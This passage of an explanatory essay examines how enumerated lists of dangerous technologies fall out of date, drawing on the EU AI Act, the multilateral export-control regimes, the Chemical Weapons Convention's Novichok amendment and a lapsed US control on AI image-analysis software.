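# Keeping lists of dangerous AI uses up to date as capabilities change

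## What enumerated lists do and how they go out of date

In law, an enumerated list applies only to the items, uses or practices it names. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has one list of AI practices it bans and another of AI uses it permits only under certain requirements. In May 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, concluded that none of the bans covered AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent (*Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2026). The two nearest entries cover systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, and an image generator does not manipulate the person it depicts. A ban on these systems took effect on 2 December 2026, as the Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

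Any enumerated list can develop such a gap, because the people who write it can name only what they know about or foresee. Governments have dealt with this problem longest in export control, where allied states have kept shared lists of sensitive technology since 1950. The AI Act's lists are two years old, so most of the evidence on how lists go out of date comes from export control. That evidence may not fully apply to AI, because listing a use of AI is very different from listing a camera.

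### What an entry can name

An entry is one item on a list, together with the technical or legal description that defines its scope. Many entries name a thing. In *Revising export control lists* (2014), a study that draws on interviews with government officials, Samuel Evans gives the example of infrared cameras. The EU's list of dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) has an entry for imaging cameras that contain a particular kind of heat-sensing detector, whose elements respond to wavelengths between 8,000 and 14,000 nanometres, but no entry called "infrared cameras".

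An entry can instead name a use. One entry in the AI Act, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* page, reads in full "AI systems intended to be used for emotion recognition", and applies whatever technique the system uses. An entry can also name a property of a system, regardless of what its makers call it or intend to do with it. The international guidelines on missile exports single out uncrewed delivery systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. Some laws work the same way for AI, applying once a developer has used a certain amount of computation to train a model.

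A single prohibition can also name both a purpose and a set of properties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban on sexual image generators, prohibits marketing a system whose intended purpose is to make such images. It also prohibits marketing a system whose design, training or capabilities make such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, unless the system has adequate safeguards.

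How an entry goes out of date depends on whether it describes a thing, sets a numerical threshold or names a use. A description of a thing becomes outdated when engineers achieve the same function with a different design, and a threshold becomes outdated when ordinary products reach it. An entry for a use can stay current through a lot of technical change, but it fails when someone finds a harmful use that isn't on the list.

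### Control lists and the AI Act's lists

A control list names goods, software and technology whose export needs a government licence. The modern shared lists began with the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which seven Western states set up in 1950 to keep strategic goods from the communist bloc. It had 17 members, roughly NATO plus Japan and Australia, when it disbanded in March 1994. CoCom kept separate atomic, munitions and industrial lists and never published them. It also ruled on individual sales, so France would have needed its approval to export a listed computer to China. The 1954 entry for computers, which Evans quotes, was "Computors, electronic, other than office calculating machines." According to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, after 1994 CoCom's atomic list went to the Nuclear Suppliers Group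 and its munitions list to the Wassenaar Arrangement, while a much narrower dual-use list replaced the industrial one.

Those two bodies are among the four export-control regimes, informal groups of states that agree on common control lists. None is based on a treaty. Members decide everything by consensus, and each then writes the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions, according to the course text *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls*, from nonproliferation-elearning.eu. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996 and has 42 member states, covers conventional arms and dual-use technology. The Arrangement counts 22 main entries in its munitions list, including ground vehicles "specially designed or modified for military use".

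The other three regimes deal with weapons of mass destruction. Seven supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1974, after India's first nuclear test. It now has 48 participating governments and keeps two lists, one of nuclear items whose export triggers international safeguards and one of dual-use equipment. The Australia Group was formed in 1985, after UN investigators found evidence that Iran and Iraq were illicitly buying ingredients for chemical weapons from Western states. Its members, 42 states and the EU, list chemical and biological items. One is *Clostridium tetani*, the tetanus bacterium, which the Group notes in a footnote is found everywhere. The Group of Seven industrial states created the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, and it now has 35 members. They have agreed to refuse, except in exceptional cases, to export systems that can carry a 500-kilogram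 payload at least 300 kilometres, and to judge exports of a wider range of missile technology case by case.

The AI Act's lists consist mostly of uses. Article 5 lists the prohibited practices, and only new legislation can change it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series examines one entry, which bans AI systems that build or expand facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. Another entry bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

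Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI. Providers may market systems for these uses if they meet the Act's requirements. The uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The entries are fairly specific. Education, for example, includes systems that watch for prohibited behaviour by students during tests, and essential services includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud. The requirements start to apply on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6* page. The Commission can amend the list of uses itself through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

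### Three assumptions behind export controls

Evans argues that any export-control system rests on three assumptions: that officials can define the items they want to control, that they know whom to keep them from, and that they can stop the transfer. The control list depends on the first assumption, the licensing process on the second, and customs and compliance work on the third. These assumptions suited cannon and horse harness, but how well they suit AI varies from use to use.

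Evans argues that a good definition should be clear to the people who must use it, narrow enough to exclude harmless objects, and not so exact that it amounts to a blueprint. It should also stay applicable for at least as long as it takes states to amend the list. Definitions of computers repeatedly did not last that long. CoCom rewrote them several times during the 1980s because the existing text did not cover new architectures, and it eventually adopted a performance measure that it had invented and that no manufacturer used.

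A use is easier to define, since "assessing creditworthiness" means much the same whether a spreadsheet or a neural network does it. It is harder to match a use to a system. Annex III entries depend on what a system is *intended* for, but a general-purpose AI model has no single purpose, because it can perform a wide range of tasks and developers can build it into many different systems. The same model can draft a company's letters and rank its job applicants, so an inspector cannot tell from the software which use applies.

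A list of prohibited AI uses depends much less than export controls do on judging in advance who is dangerous. An export licence sorts recipients into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and Evans points out that a state can misjudge a recipient, or an ally may change sides while the equipment still works. Export controls also do nothing about misuse at home. The AI Act's prohibitions bind everyone who markets or uses a listed system in the EU, though an authority enforcing them still has to find out who ran the system.

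The assumption of control is the doubtful one. Evans already had doubts about it for desktop 3D printers and gene synthesisers, whose users can devise new applications within days or weeks, while control lists take months or years to change. AI uses look more like these than like missile parts. A provider can watch for misuse and block it if the system runs on its own servers, but mostly cannot once people have downloaded the model. In the preamble to the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council suggest that a provider with effective control, for instance through a web interface, could follow up cases of misuse. The corrective steps they expect depend on how the provider distributes the system, including whether it is released as open source. The assumption therefore holds reasonably well for hosted services but mostly fails for models on private computers, where the law is left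 to punish the user afterwards.

### Misfit and delay

A list is under-inclusive if it leaves out something dangerous and over-inclusive if it covers something harmless. Annex III lists AI systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance, but not for motor insurance. If pricing by AI can do comparable harm to drivers, the entry is under-inclusive. In a small case of over-inclusion, the Russian translation of the Wassenaar lists' entry on unmanned aerial vehicles also covered model aircraft, and the member states agreed to add a note exempting them.

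Both faults depend on what the list is for, so neither is purely technical. During much of the Cold War, the United States wanted CoCom to control anything that would strengthen the Soviet economy, because it reasoned that military power depends on economic strength. Most European members wanted to control only goods that contributed directly and significantly to military capability. Ordinary industrial machinery therefore met only the American test for listing. Evans notes that the text of the lists often grew longer as the Europeans won exemptions, since a narrow entry takes more words than a broad one.

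Broader wording helps a list cover more of the items it should, but it usually also brings in items that don't need control. The regimes have tried to reduce this trade-off with catch-all clauses, which control unlisted items based on their suspected end use.

Both faults get worse over time. The delay in updating a list has three parts. *Recognition lag* is the time between a danger appearing and an authority noticing it. *Decision lag* runs from then until a decision to amend the list, and *implementation lag* from that decision until the amendment becomes binding. Suppose people start using AI for some harmful new purpose in January 2027. An authority identifies the pattern nine months later, in October 2027. Legislators agree on a new entry 14 months after that, in December 2028, and the entry becomes binding after another nine months, in September 2029. By then, the harmful use has been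 unlisted for 32 months.

If an entry contains a number, that number can also go out of date before the entry takes effect. Suppose the drafters in this example settle the figure in October 2027, 23 months before anyone has to comply. If the performance they are measuring doubles every 24 months, it will nearly double over those 23 months (2 to the power 23/24 is about 1.9). If it doubles every eight months, it will grow more than sevenfold (2 to the power 23/8 is about 7.3). The Wassenaar states faced the slower version of this problem with computers in the 1990s. Changes took around two years to get from proposal into national law, and performance was likely to double in the meantime, so delegates had to guess how high to set the limit. If they set it too low, it would burden ordinary commercial machines by the time the entry applied.

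Evans demands that a definition outlast the amendment process. In the example, a definition that stays useful for less than 23 months is out of date on the day it takes effect.

The parts of the delay have different causes, so shortening one may do nothing for the others. In the Wassenaar system, implementation is immediate in countries that use the common lists directly but can take almost a year in countries that must translate or restructure them. Decision lag depends on who has to agree. Noticing a technology earlier reduces recognition lag but does not make the technology easier to list. According to Evans, states that wait for a prototype or for production can write a better definition, but by then a large commercial market may exist, or other countries may have learned to make the technology. Removal goes through the same stages, so an entry that has become pointless stays on the list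 until somebody notices and the members act.

### Rules and standards

Nearly all of this delay arises because most enumerated lists must specify conduct before it occurs. Lawyers call a provision a rule if it fixes in advance what the law forbids or requires, as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour does. A standard, such as the duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves part of that question for an official or a court to decide afterwards on the facts. A standard can apply to unforeseen conduct without being amended, but people subject to it may learn only after they act what it required of them.

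The difference is one of degree, and entries on control lists vary widely. The infrared-camera entry, which specifies wavelengths, is close to a pure rule, while "specially designed for military use" leaves a licensing officer considerably more to decide. According to Evans, exporters can more easily tell whether a specific list covers their product, but officials must update it constantly, and covering everything of concern makes it very complicated. A broad list needs less maintenance but more people to interpret it when licence applications come in. The state has to pay for a sizeable bureaucracy in both cases.

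The EU's new ban on sexual image generators is a list entry that includes a standard. A provider whose system was not meant for such images, but could foreseeably and reproducibly produce them, must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. As filtering methods improve, the duty becomes stricter without any change to the text, which removes one reason to amend the entry. But providers may still have to wait for authorities and courts to decide the first cases before they know whether their filters are good enough, and those decisions will describe the state of the art at the time of those cases.

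## How multilateral control lists are amended

In December 2019 the Wassenaar states added an entry for cyber warfare software to their munitions list. *Wassenaar Arrangement Updates* (Griffiths 2020), a presentation by the head of the Arrangement's secretariat at a Tokyo seminar two months later, includes it among several new entries. An entry like this begins as one government's proposal, and each country then writes it into its own law, usually more than a year after the proposal. The procedure is well documented, but members keep their deliberations confidential, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, so outsiders cannot follow a particular draft through the negotiations.

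### From a proposal to a common text

Only a government can propose a change, but the idea often comes from someone else. Evans found that defence ministries suggest many of the additions, and intelligence agencies or arms makers suggest some. Companies more often want an entry removed, because they need a licence for a product that foreign competitors can sell without one. Most proposals modify an existing entry rather than add or remove one. Such a proposal may start when a licensing officer notices that exporters keep misreading the text. In the United States, the Commerce Department holds regular advisory meetings at which companies, academics and non-profit groups can suggest changes.

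The government then fills in a form with 13 sections, in which it gives the current and proposed wording and a technical justification. It also states whether countries outside the Arrangement supply the item, whether states could control it, and whether another regime already controls it. A dual-use item must also be a major or key element of some military capability, and members must be able to specify it objectively. In a 2007 proposal on fibre lasers, the justification was that light, battery-powered lasers could produce "credible man-portable laser dazzle weapons", dangerous to the naked eye at hundreds of metres or more. For munitions, according to Griffiths, the only criterion is that the item is specially designed or modified for military use, so the sponsors of the cyber warfare entry did not have to show, for instance, that the software was unavailable elsewhere.

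Governments usually upload their proposals to a secure network in early March. The Experts Group, made up of the national officials who negotiate the lists, meets for two weeks in June. Delegates accept some proposals quickly and form technical working groups for the difficult ones, and any state may offer a counter-proposal. At the end of the session, a poll records each state's position. Over the summer, delegates hold informal meetings and bilateral talks to look for technical parameters that everyone can accept. In the autumn, the group agrees on a text, drops the proposal or carries it over to the next year. By an unwritten rule, a proposal can remain under discussion for three years, after which its sponsor has to withdraw and reformulate it.

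That was the calendar when Evans wrote in 2014. *Updating the control lists*, a later training script from the French public agency Expertise France, describes three sessions, in April, June and September, with the final binding vote in September. A text passes only if no state present maintains a reservation. A text that passes goes to a working group on policy and then to the plenary, the yearly December meeting of all members, which also decides by consensus.

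In 2019 the members worked through some 288 papers, considered 102 proposals and agreed on about 52% of them. Evans had put the usual number of proposals at about 60 a year. The success rate is a poor measure of how easily a new technology gets onto the list, because the total includes clarifications and editorial corrections as well as additions. The timetable is more informative. A proposal submitted in March takes nine months if it is agreed at that December's plenary, and 33 months if it succeeds in its third year.

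### From the plenary to national law

A plenary decision may start to bind exporters on different dates in different member states, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page. Most governments have to take further steps before a new entry applies. Israel is not a member, but its export control law refers to the Wassenaar list "as periodically updated", according to Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*, so a new entry applies there immediately.

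Expertise France describes three stages through which changes to the munitions list reach French law after the plenary. In the first half of the following year, the EU copies the changes into its common military list, which does not bind member states. In the second half, the Commission puts them into a directive, in 24 languages, that member states must transpose. France then amends its own decree in the first quarter of the next year. On this schedule, the cyber warfare entry of December 2019 would have reached French law in early 2021, 13 to 15 months after the plenary.

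Changes to dual-use controls become law faster, because the EU combines the four regimes' lists in one regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Commission adopted an update reflecting recent regime decisions on 8 September 2025, but it had not yet been published in the Official Journal when Helder (2025) wrote *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*. The Commission announced the update for the 2025 decisions on 14 September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). That was about nine months after the 2025 Wassenaar plenary. The parliamentary stage can be short. British ministers laid list amendments before Parliament on 3 November 2026 that were due to take effect on 1 December, according to the official notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

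The United States offers the best series of dates because its Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, publishes a rule whenever it incorporates Wassenaar decisions into its own control list. The Bureau has often split a year's decisions in two. After the 2018 plenary, the Bureau's *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2019) covered only recently developed technologies that the Bureau considered essential to national security. The rest followed in its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020).

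The Bureau of Industry and Security split the 2019 decisions in the same way. It adopted controls on six technologies first, in *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2020), and the others in *Export Administration Regulations* (2021). From the 2021 plenary, it adopted controls on four technologies in August 2022 and the remaining decisions in *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). The table also includes the 2017 and 2022 plenaries, which have one rule each, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018) and *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). It counts calendar months from the December of each plenary.

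| Plenary | US rule published | Months after plenary | What the rule covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 24 October 2018 | 10 | 2017 agreements |
| December 2018 | 23 May 2019 | 5 | Part: recently developed technologies |
| December 2018 | 11 September 2020 | 21 | Remaining decisions |
| December 2019 | 5 October 2020 | 10 | Part: six technologies |
| December 2019 | 29 March 2021 | 15 | Remaining decisions |
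| December 2021 | 15 August 2022 | 8 | Part: four technologies |
| December 2021 | 24 February 2023 | 14 | Remaining decisions |
| December 2022 | 18 October 2023 | 10 | 2022 decisions (interim final rule) |

The technologies that the Bureau prioritized took five to ten months, and the rest took 14 to 21. Splitting the package did not reliably speed up the urgent part, since the six technologies from 2019 took as long as the rules for 2017 and 2022. Including the nine months from March to December, an American exporter would first have faced a new control 14 to 30 months after a government proposed it, or later if the proposal needed a second year of negotiation. Evans's estimate of two years for the 1990s is therefore still about right.

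Some of this delay postponed the loosening of controls rather than leaving something dangerous uncontrolled. The March 2021 rule revised 22 entries, and the changes generally narrowed or clarified them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Updates Reporting Requirements Relating to Mass Market Encryption Items*. Where a change narrowed an entry, exporters needed licences for another 15 months for goods that the members had already agreed to release.

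### How the other regimes differ

The other three regimes handle far fewer proposals and have simpler procedures for reviewing them. According to Evans, none of the four can change a list in less than a year.

The Australia Group receives between zero and just under a dozen proposals a year to change its control lists. The Australian government circulates them, and members discuss them at a meeting between plenaries but do most of the work at the plenary itself. The Group has no standard procedure for proposals and no permanent technical body, although it has convened experts on particular subjects such as synthetic biology. On chemicals, it generally waits for the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention to change their lists and then follows. If the matter is urgent and the Convention's members cannot agree, the Group is likely to try for consensus on its own.

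The Missile Technology Control Regime receives between a few and a dozen proposals a year, which members share through the French foreign ministry. Its technical experts discuss missile and drone technology in general, along with any proposals. The chair then asks each member whether it supports the text of a proposal or has a reservation, and proposals that everyone supports go to the plenary. Members cannot reintroduce a proposal that has not reached consensus after two years of discussion.

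The Nuclear Suppliers Group went longest without a systematic review. By 2010, apart from occasional ad hoc changes, its list of specifically nuclear items had stayed largely the same since the 1970s and its dual-use list since the 1990s. A technical working group had pointed out in 2009 that some control parameters were no longer relevant. Members then reviewed both lists from 2010 to 2013, in nine official sessions of about a week each, and approved 54 of roughly 120 proposals. They had no standard proposal form until this review. Their experience suggests that a list can stay unchanged for decades, even when members are willing to update it, because they have no regular meeting to review it.

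### Removing and relaxing entries

Because removals also need consensus, a single member can keep an outdated entry on a list. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, a government that wants a removal usually argues that the item no longer meets one of the selection criteria, for example because manufacturers in non-member countries now sell it. At the December 2025 plenary, members removed entries for certain temperature sensors and for underwater vision and light systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

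Members relax entries more often than they delete them, but cutting text from an entry does not always relax the control. In an example from Expertise France, members deleted the performance criteria from the entry on submarine diesel engines, so it now covers every diesel engine specially designed for a submarine. They also changed the test for controlling weapon sights from magnification to electronic image processing, because image processing better identified military equipment.

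Regimes differ in how willing they are to remove items from their lists. The Nuclear Suppliers Group deleted very little in its review because members preferred to keep the lists strict to prevent proliferation and to consider commercial interests when deciding on individual licences. They removed controls only where the listing itself burdened industry. This approach works if licensing officers can tell a harmless sale from a dangerous one, but exporters still have to apply for licences they nearly always get. Under this approach, an outdated entry also does less visible damage than a missing one, which may be why so few people propose deletions.

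### A treaty with deadlines

Wassenaar members follow a regular calendar but face no deadline, because they can carry a proposal over and each state chooses when to change its law. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a written timetable. Its Annex on Chemicals contains three lists, called Schedules. Schedule 1 covers the most toxic chemicals known to have been used as weapons, along with their key ingredients. States must declare certain activities involving listed chemicals and accept inspections of those activities.

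Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, changes to the chemical lists follow a simpler procedure than ordinary amendments, which need a special conference, a majority of all member states with no vote against, and ratification by every state that voted in favour. The Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, evaluates the proposed change. The OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, then recommends adopting or rejecting it. If no state objects within 90 days, the recommendation stands. If one does, the Conference of all member states decides at its next session. An approved change binds every member 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council or the Conference sets another period.

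The Schedules stayed the same from April 1997 until June 2020. The change followed an attack on 4 March 2018, when someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent, a type that was on none of the Schedules. OPCW laboratories had confirmed the chemical's identity by 12 April. Guatemala raised the idea of amending the Schedules that month, and Russia asked the OPCW's staff to draft a change. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) says the states making these calls did not fully appreciate that only a formal request from a member state could start the amendment procedure. A second poisoning, in nearby Amesbury on 30 June, killed one person. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a proposal on 16 October 2018, 226 days after the Salisbury attack.

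The table compares the written limits with what happened next. The dates come mainly from two 2019 OPCW documents, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* and *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1*.

| Step | Limit in Article XV | Novichok proposal | Days since proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days after receipt | 14 December 2018 | 59 |
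| Executive Council's recommendation | 90 days after receipt | 14 January 2019 | 90 |
| Objection by any state | 90 days after recommendation | 9 April 2019 | 175 |
| Decision by the Conference | Next session | 27 November 2019 | 407 |
| Entry into force | 180 days after notification | 7 June 2020 | 600 |

The objection came from Russia, which had distanced itself from the Council's consensus in January without opposing the decision. Russia had also submitted a rival proposal of five elements in November 2018. Kelle reports that the Council voted it down in February 2019, largely because the OPCW's staff had concluded that one element did not qualify for Schedule 1. Burundi then objected to the rejection, so both proposals went to the Conference. Russia negotiated with the three other sponsors and submitted a modified version in September, according to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of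 the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The Conference adopted the two proposals together by consensus.

If no one had objected, the original proposal could have taken effect around 11 October 2019, 360 days after it was submitted. The dispute therefore added about eight months. It also made the list longer, because two of the four new entries, one for a single chemical and one for a group of carbamates, came only from the Russian proposal.

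This contested amendment took 600 days, or about 20 months, which is no longer than many routine Wassenaar changes take to reach American law. An uncontested one would have taken about 12 months, less than any of the US cases above. The deadlines mainly limited how long any one stage could last. A Wassenaar member can hold up a proposal until it lapses, whereas Russia's objection only moved the decision to a body that had to consider it within the year.

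But the timetable starts only when a state files a proposal. The OPCW's scientific advisers looked at Novichoks in 2011, seven years before the Salisbury attack, and found nothing to confirm the published accounts of them, which gave contradictory chemical structures. The change to the list became binding 826 days after the attack. More than a quarter of that time passed before the first deadline began to run, and faster voting would not have shortened that part.

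The gap was less serious than it sounds, because the Schedules determine only which chemicals fall under the treaty's verification measures, not what counts as a chemical weapon. Using a Novichok to poison someone was already illegal in 2018, but the treaty imposed no duty to declare these chemicals and submit to inspections. Even once added, that duty may reach national law late. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date the changes came into force for Canada, one of the original sponsors. In August 2020, two months after the entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that was still unlisted.

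### What consensus buys and what it costs

The export-control regimes have a good reason to put up with unanimity. Their decisions are only politically binding (Brockmann 2019, *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls*), so a state that lost a vote would have no legal duty to apply the result. If that state made the item, its exporters could take over the market that the others had given up. When all 42 Wassenaar members accept a text, each has at least agreed to apply it, and their industries face roughly the same restrictions once the slower governments have implemented it.

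Consensus also produces lists that outsiders are willing to use. Since 2004 a UN Security Council resolution has required every state to have adequate export controls, and copying an existing list is much easier than writing one. Brockmann notes that a growing number of non-members adopt the regimes' lists voluntarily, and the Wassenaar Arrangement publishes its munitions list separately to help them. Few commit formally. When SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reviewed the Australia Group's work in 2022, only Kazakhstan had formally notified the Group that it would adhere to the Group's guidelines and lists, though Chile had announced that it intended to. Informal copying extends the lists' reach well beyond the regimes' members, but a non-member can stop updating its copy without telling anyone.

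Because amendments need unanimous agreement, any member can stop any change, for any reason. According to Evans, several states have blocked every amendment in a given year to make a larger political point. Agreement also gets harder as membership grows and becomes more diverse. Wassenaar began with 33 members, nearly twice as many as CoCom, and has since added nine. A Washington think tank, whose report WorldECR (2024) summarised, blamed the Arrangement's slowness on the unanimity rule, the single plenary each year and the lack of any workable way to expel a member. Russia had prompted much of this criticism by blocking new entries, and it could not be expelled without its own vote.

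Even in this condition, the regime can still revise and remove some existing entries. At the 2025 plenary the members, including Russia, agreed on the removals and on changes to entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes. The chair's statement on that year's results mentions no entry for a new technology.

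## Technologies the control lists were slow to cover

A routine amendment takes one to three years to reach exporters, but some dangerous technologies stayed off the control lists for much longer. In one case the members acted fairly quickly but chose wording that took them four years to correct.

### Nuclear equipment with ordinary uses

Until 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group listed only materials and equipment especially designed or prepared for nuclear use. A government that wanted nuclear weapons could buy unlisted industrial goods and use them to build the listed equipment itself. Supplier governments knew this. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based on British archives, quotes an official who in January 1979 described "grey area" items as ones "with respectable uses, usually outside the nuclear field", and more sensitive uses within it. The official wrote that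 treating every such export as suspect would penalise British trade, while accepting any plausible stated purpose risked diversion.

As early as 1976 the British government knew that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, which control the power supply of electric motors. Lifts and many other machines use them, but a few types run at frequencies high enough to drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. British officials first asked manufacturers not to sell these to Pakistan. The trade department reluctantly accepted an export control in October 1978, the same year that Pakistan had working centrifuges. Britain then tried to persuade other governments to follow, starting with five countries that it believed made inverters and six more that it thought could.

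The Nuclear Suppliers Group was the obvious place to agree on a common control, but it held no full meeting between September 1977 and March 1991. Stewart traces this mainly to France, which refused to make nuclear sales conditional on international inspection of all the buyer's nuclear facilities. The other members could not change France's position, and the United States had turned its attention to the reprocessing of spent fuel. The group let its meetings lapse instead of working on other problems, such as dual-use goods. In *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (1993), Strulak puts more weight on some suppliers' commercial interests. Strulak, who chaired the group's 1992 meeting, does not blame the Cold War, because countries from both East and West had tried to revive the group.

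Iraq exploited the gap on a larger scale. In 1981 it chose an old method of enriching uranium with large electromagnets, partly because no supplier's nuclear control list covered the main equipment, machine tools or software, according to exportcontrols.info's *EMIS Procurement*. Six European companies sold Iraq more than 5,600 tonnes of soft iron for the magnets. Iraq's first production plant needed almost 1,500 high-voltage power supplies. Iraq bought about 40 from seven companies, in orders small enough to avoid suspicion, and copied several of them. It also bought graphite one grade below nuclear grade, because nuclear-grade graphite would have required an export permit.

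Foreign governments discovered this programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, so the recognition lag was about ten years. In Pakistan's case, Britain recognised the danger early, so almost all of the delay was decision lag.

The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *Licensing Mass Destruction* documents that the US Commerce Department licensed more than $1.5 billion worth of sensitive exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990, most of them dual-use. American officials already had the power to refuse these sales but approved them. A longer list might not have stopped Iraq, because listing an item only gives licensing officers the chance to refuse its export.

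After the war, the suppliers moved quickly. Twenty-six states met in The Hague in March 1991 and set up a working group, which met four times in nine months. In April 1992, 27 states adopted guidelines and a list of about 65 items, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *1992 Public statement Warsaw* (1992). The controls took effect on 1 January 1993, very close to the end-of-1992 target a British minister had given Parliament (Hansard, 1992). One reason for the controls, according to the group's history, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), was that a treaty member had bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to build listed equipment.

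France's position had also changed. In March 1991 it indicated that it was ready to accept the inspection condition, and it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year. Stewart also cites the chair of the working group, who thought the war supplied the political support for a quick agreement but denied that members had suddenly discovered the dual-use problem because of Iraq.

### Software for analysing satellite images

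The United States can list an item before the other Wassenaar states agree to. In April 2012 the Bureau of Industry and Security created a series of temporary entries, known as 0Y521, for items that seem to need control but fit no existing entry. The Commerce Department can add an item, with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, if the item may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or if there are foreign policy reasons to control it.

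A temporary entry lasts one year. The Bureau may extend it twice, by a year each time, but only if the government has proposed a multilateral control to the relevant regime. After three years, the entry can continue only if the Under Secretary who heads the Bureau determines that this serves national security or foreign policy. Otherwise the item becomes "EAR99", the category for goods covered by American export rules but not specified on the control list. Most EAR99 goods need no licence for most destinations.

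On 6 January 2020 the Bureau used this series for a piece of AI software, under the code 0D521. The entry, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), applies to software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition model, to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds (sets of points that map a surface). The software must do all four of the following:

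1. It has a graphical interface in which the user identifies objects, such as vehicles or houses, to extract positive and negative examples of the object of interest.
2. It reduces variation between pixels by normalising the scale, colour and rotation of the positive examples.
3. It trains the network to detect the object from both sets of examples.
4. It finds objects in imagery with the trained network, by matching their rotational pattern to that of the positive examples.

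From the day of publication, exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada, so there was no implementation lag. The Bureau invited comments afterwards. Waiting for Wassenaar would have taken at least a year, because the members had just met. *Wassenaar Nations Set New Export Controls* (Meyers, 2020) reported that their December 2019 plenary had agreed on new controls in areas such as suborbital vehicles and chip lithography.

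The United States submitted its proposal to Wassenaar within the first year, but the pandemic kept the members from formally meeting in 2020. The Bureau extended the entry to January 2022 in *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021). It extended the entry again, to 6 January 2023, in *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), explaining that the limited talks of 2021 had left too little time for the proposal. Lack of time cannot be the whole explanation, because the members agreed in 2021 on the four technologies that the United States began to control in August 2022. The satellite software was either a lower priority or harder to agree on.

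The members next held a plenary on 30 November and 1 December 2022, their first since 2019, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). The temporary entry then had five weeks left, and it almost certainly lapsed on 6 January 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security must publish any extension, but in June 2026 its *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still gave that date and recorded no amendment after January 2022.

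The entry's text is still in the regulations, so a reader could easily think the control is still in force. The same table includes an epoxy whose listing expired in November 2016, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

The Under Secretary could have extended the entry, so the three-year limit did not force this outcome. The government may have decided that a control binding only American exporters was no longer worth having, since foreign companies could sell similar software without a licence.

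By 2023 the definition also fitted fewer of the tools that do this work. Google researchers had introduced the vision transformer, an alternative to the convolutional network, in October 2020, and the entry does not cover software that trains only transformers. It also does not cover software built on a model such as Meta's Segment Anything, released in April 2023, if the software outlines objects without any training by the user. Convolutional networks remained in wide use, so the entry still described some of these tools. But software had to meet all four conditions to be covered, so a developer could avoid the entry by changing one step, for instance by training the network on rotated copies of each example instead of normalising the rotation.

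Some of this narrowness comes from the design of the series. Its table requires a description that matches an item "by model number" or by a broader descriptor. That works for a particular epoxy, but image analysis can reach the same result by many methods, so an entry that describes only one of them soon becomes outdated.

### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar states made the opposite mistake in December 2013, when they added internet surveillance systems and "intrusion software" to their lists, according to Wikipedia's article on the Arrangement. Concern about commercial spyware had grown since March 2011, when Egyptian protesters entered state security offices and found a sales offer for the surveillance program FinFisher. The members acted within 33 months of the discovery, which is quick for a new category of technology.

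The members defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective measures. It also had to extract or modify data, or change the normal execution of a program so that it would run instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems and programs used to create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the "technology" (technical information) for developing it, but not intrusion software itself.

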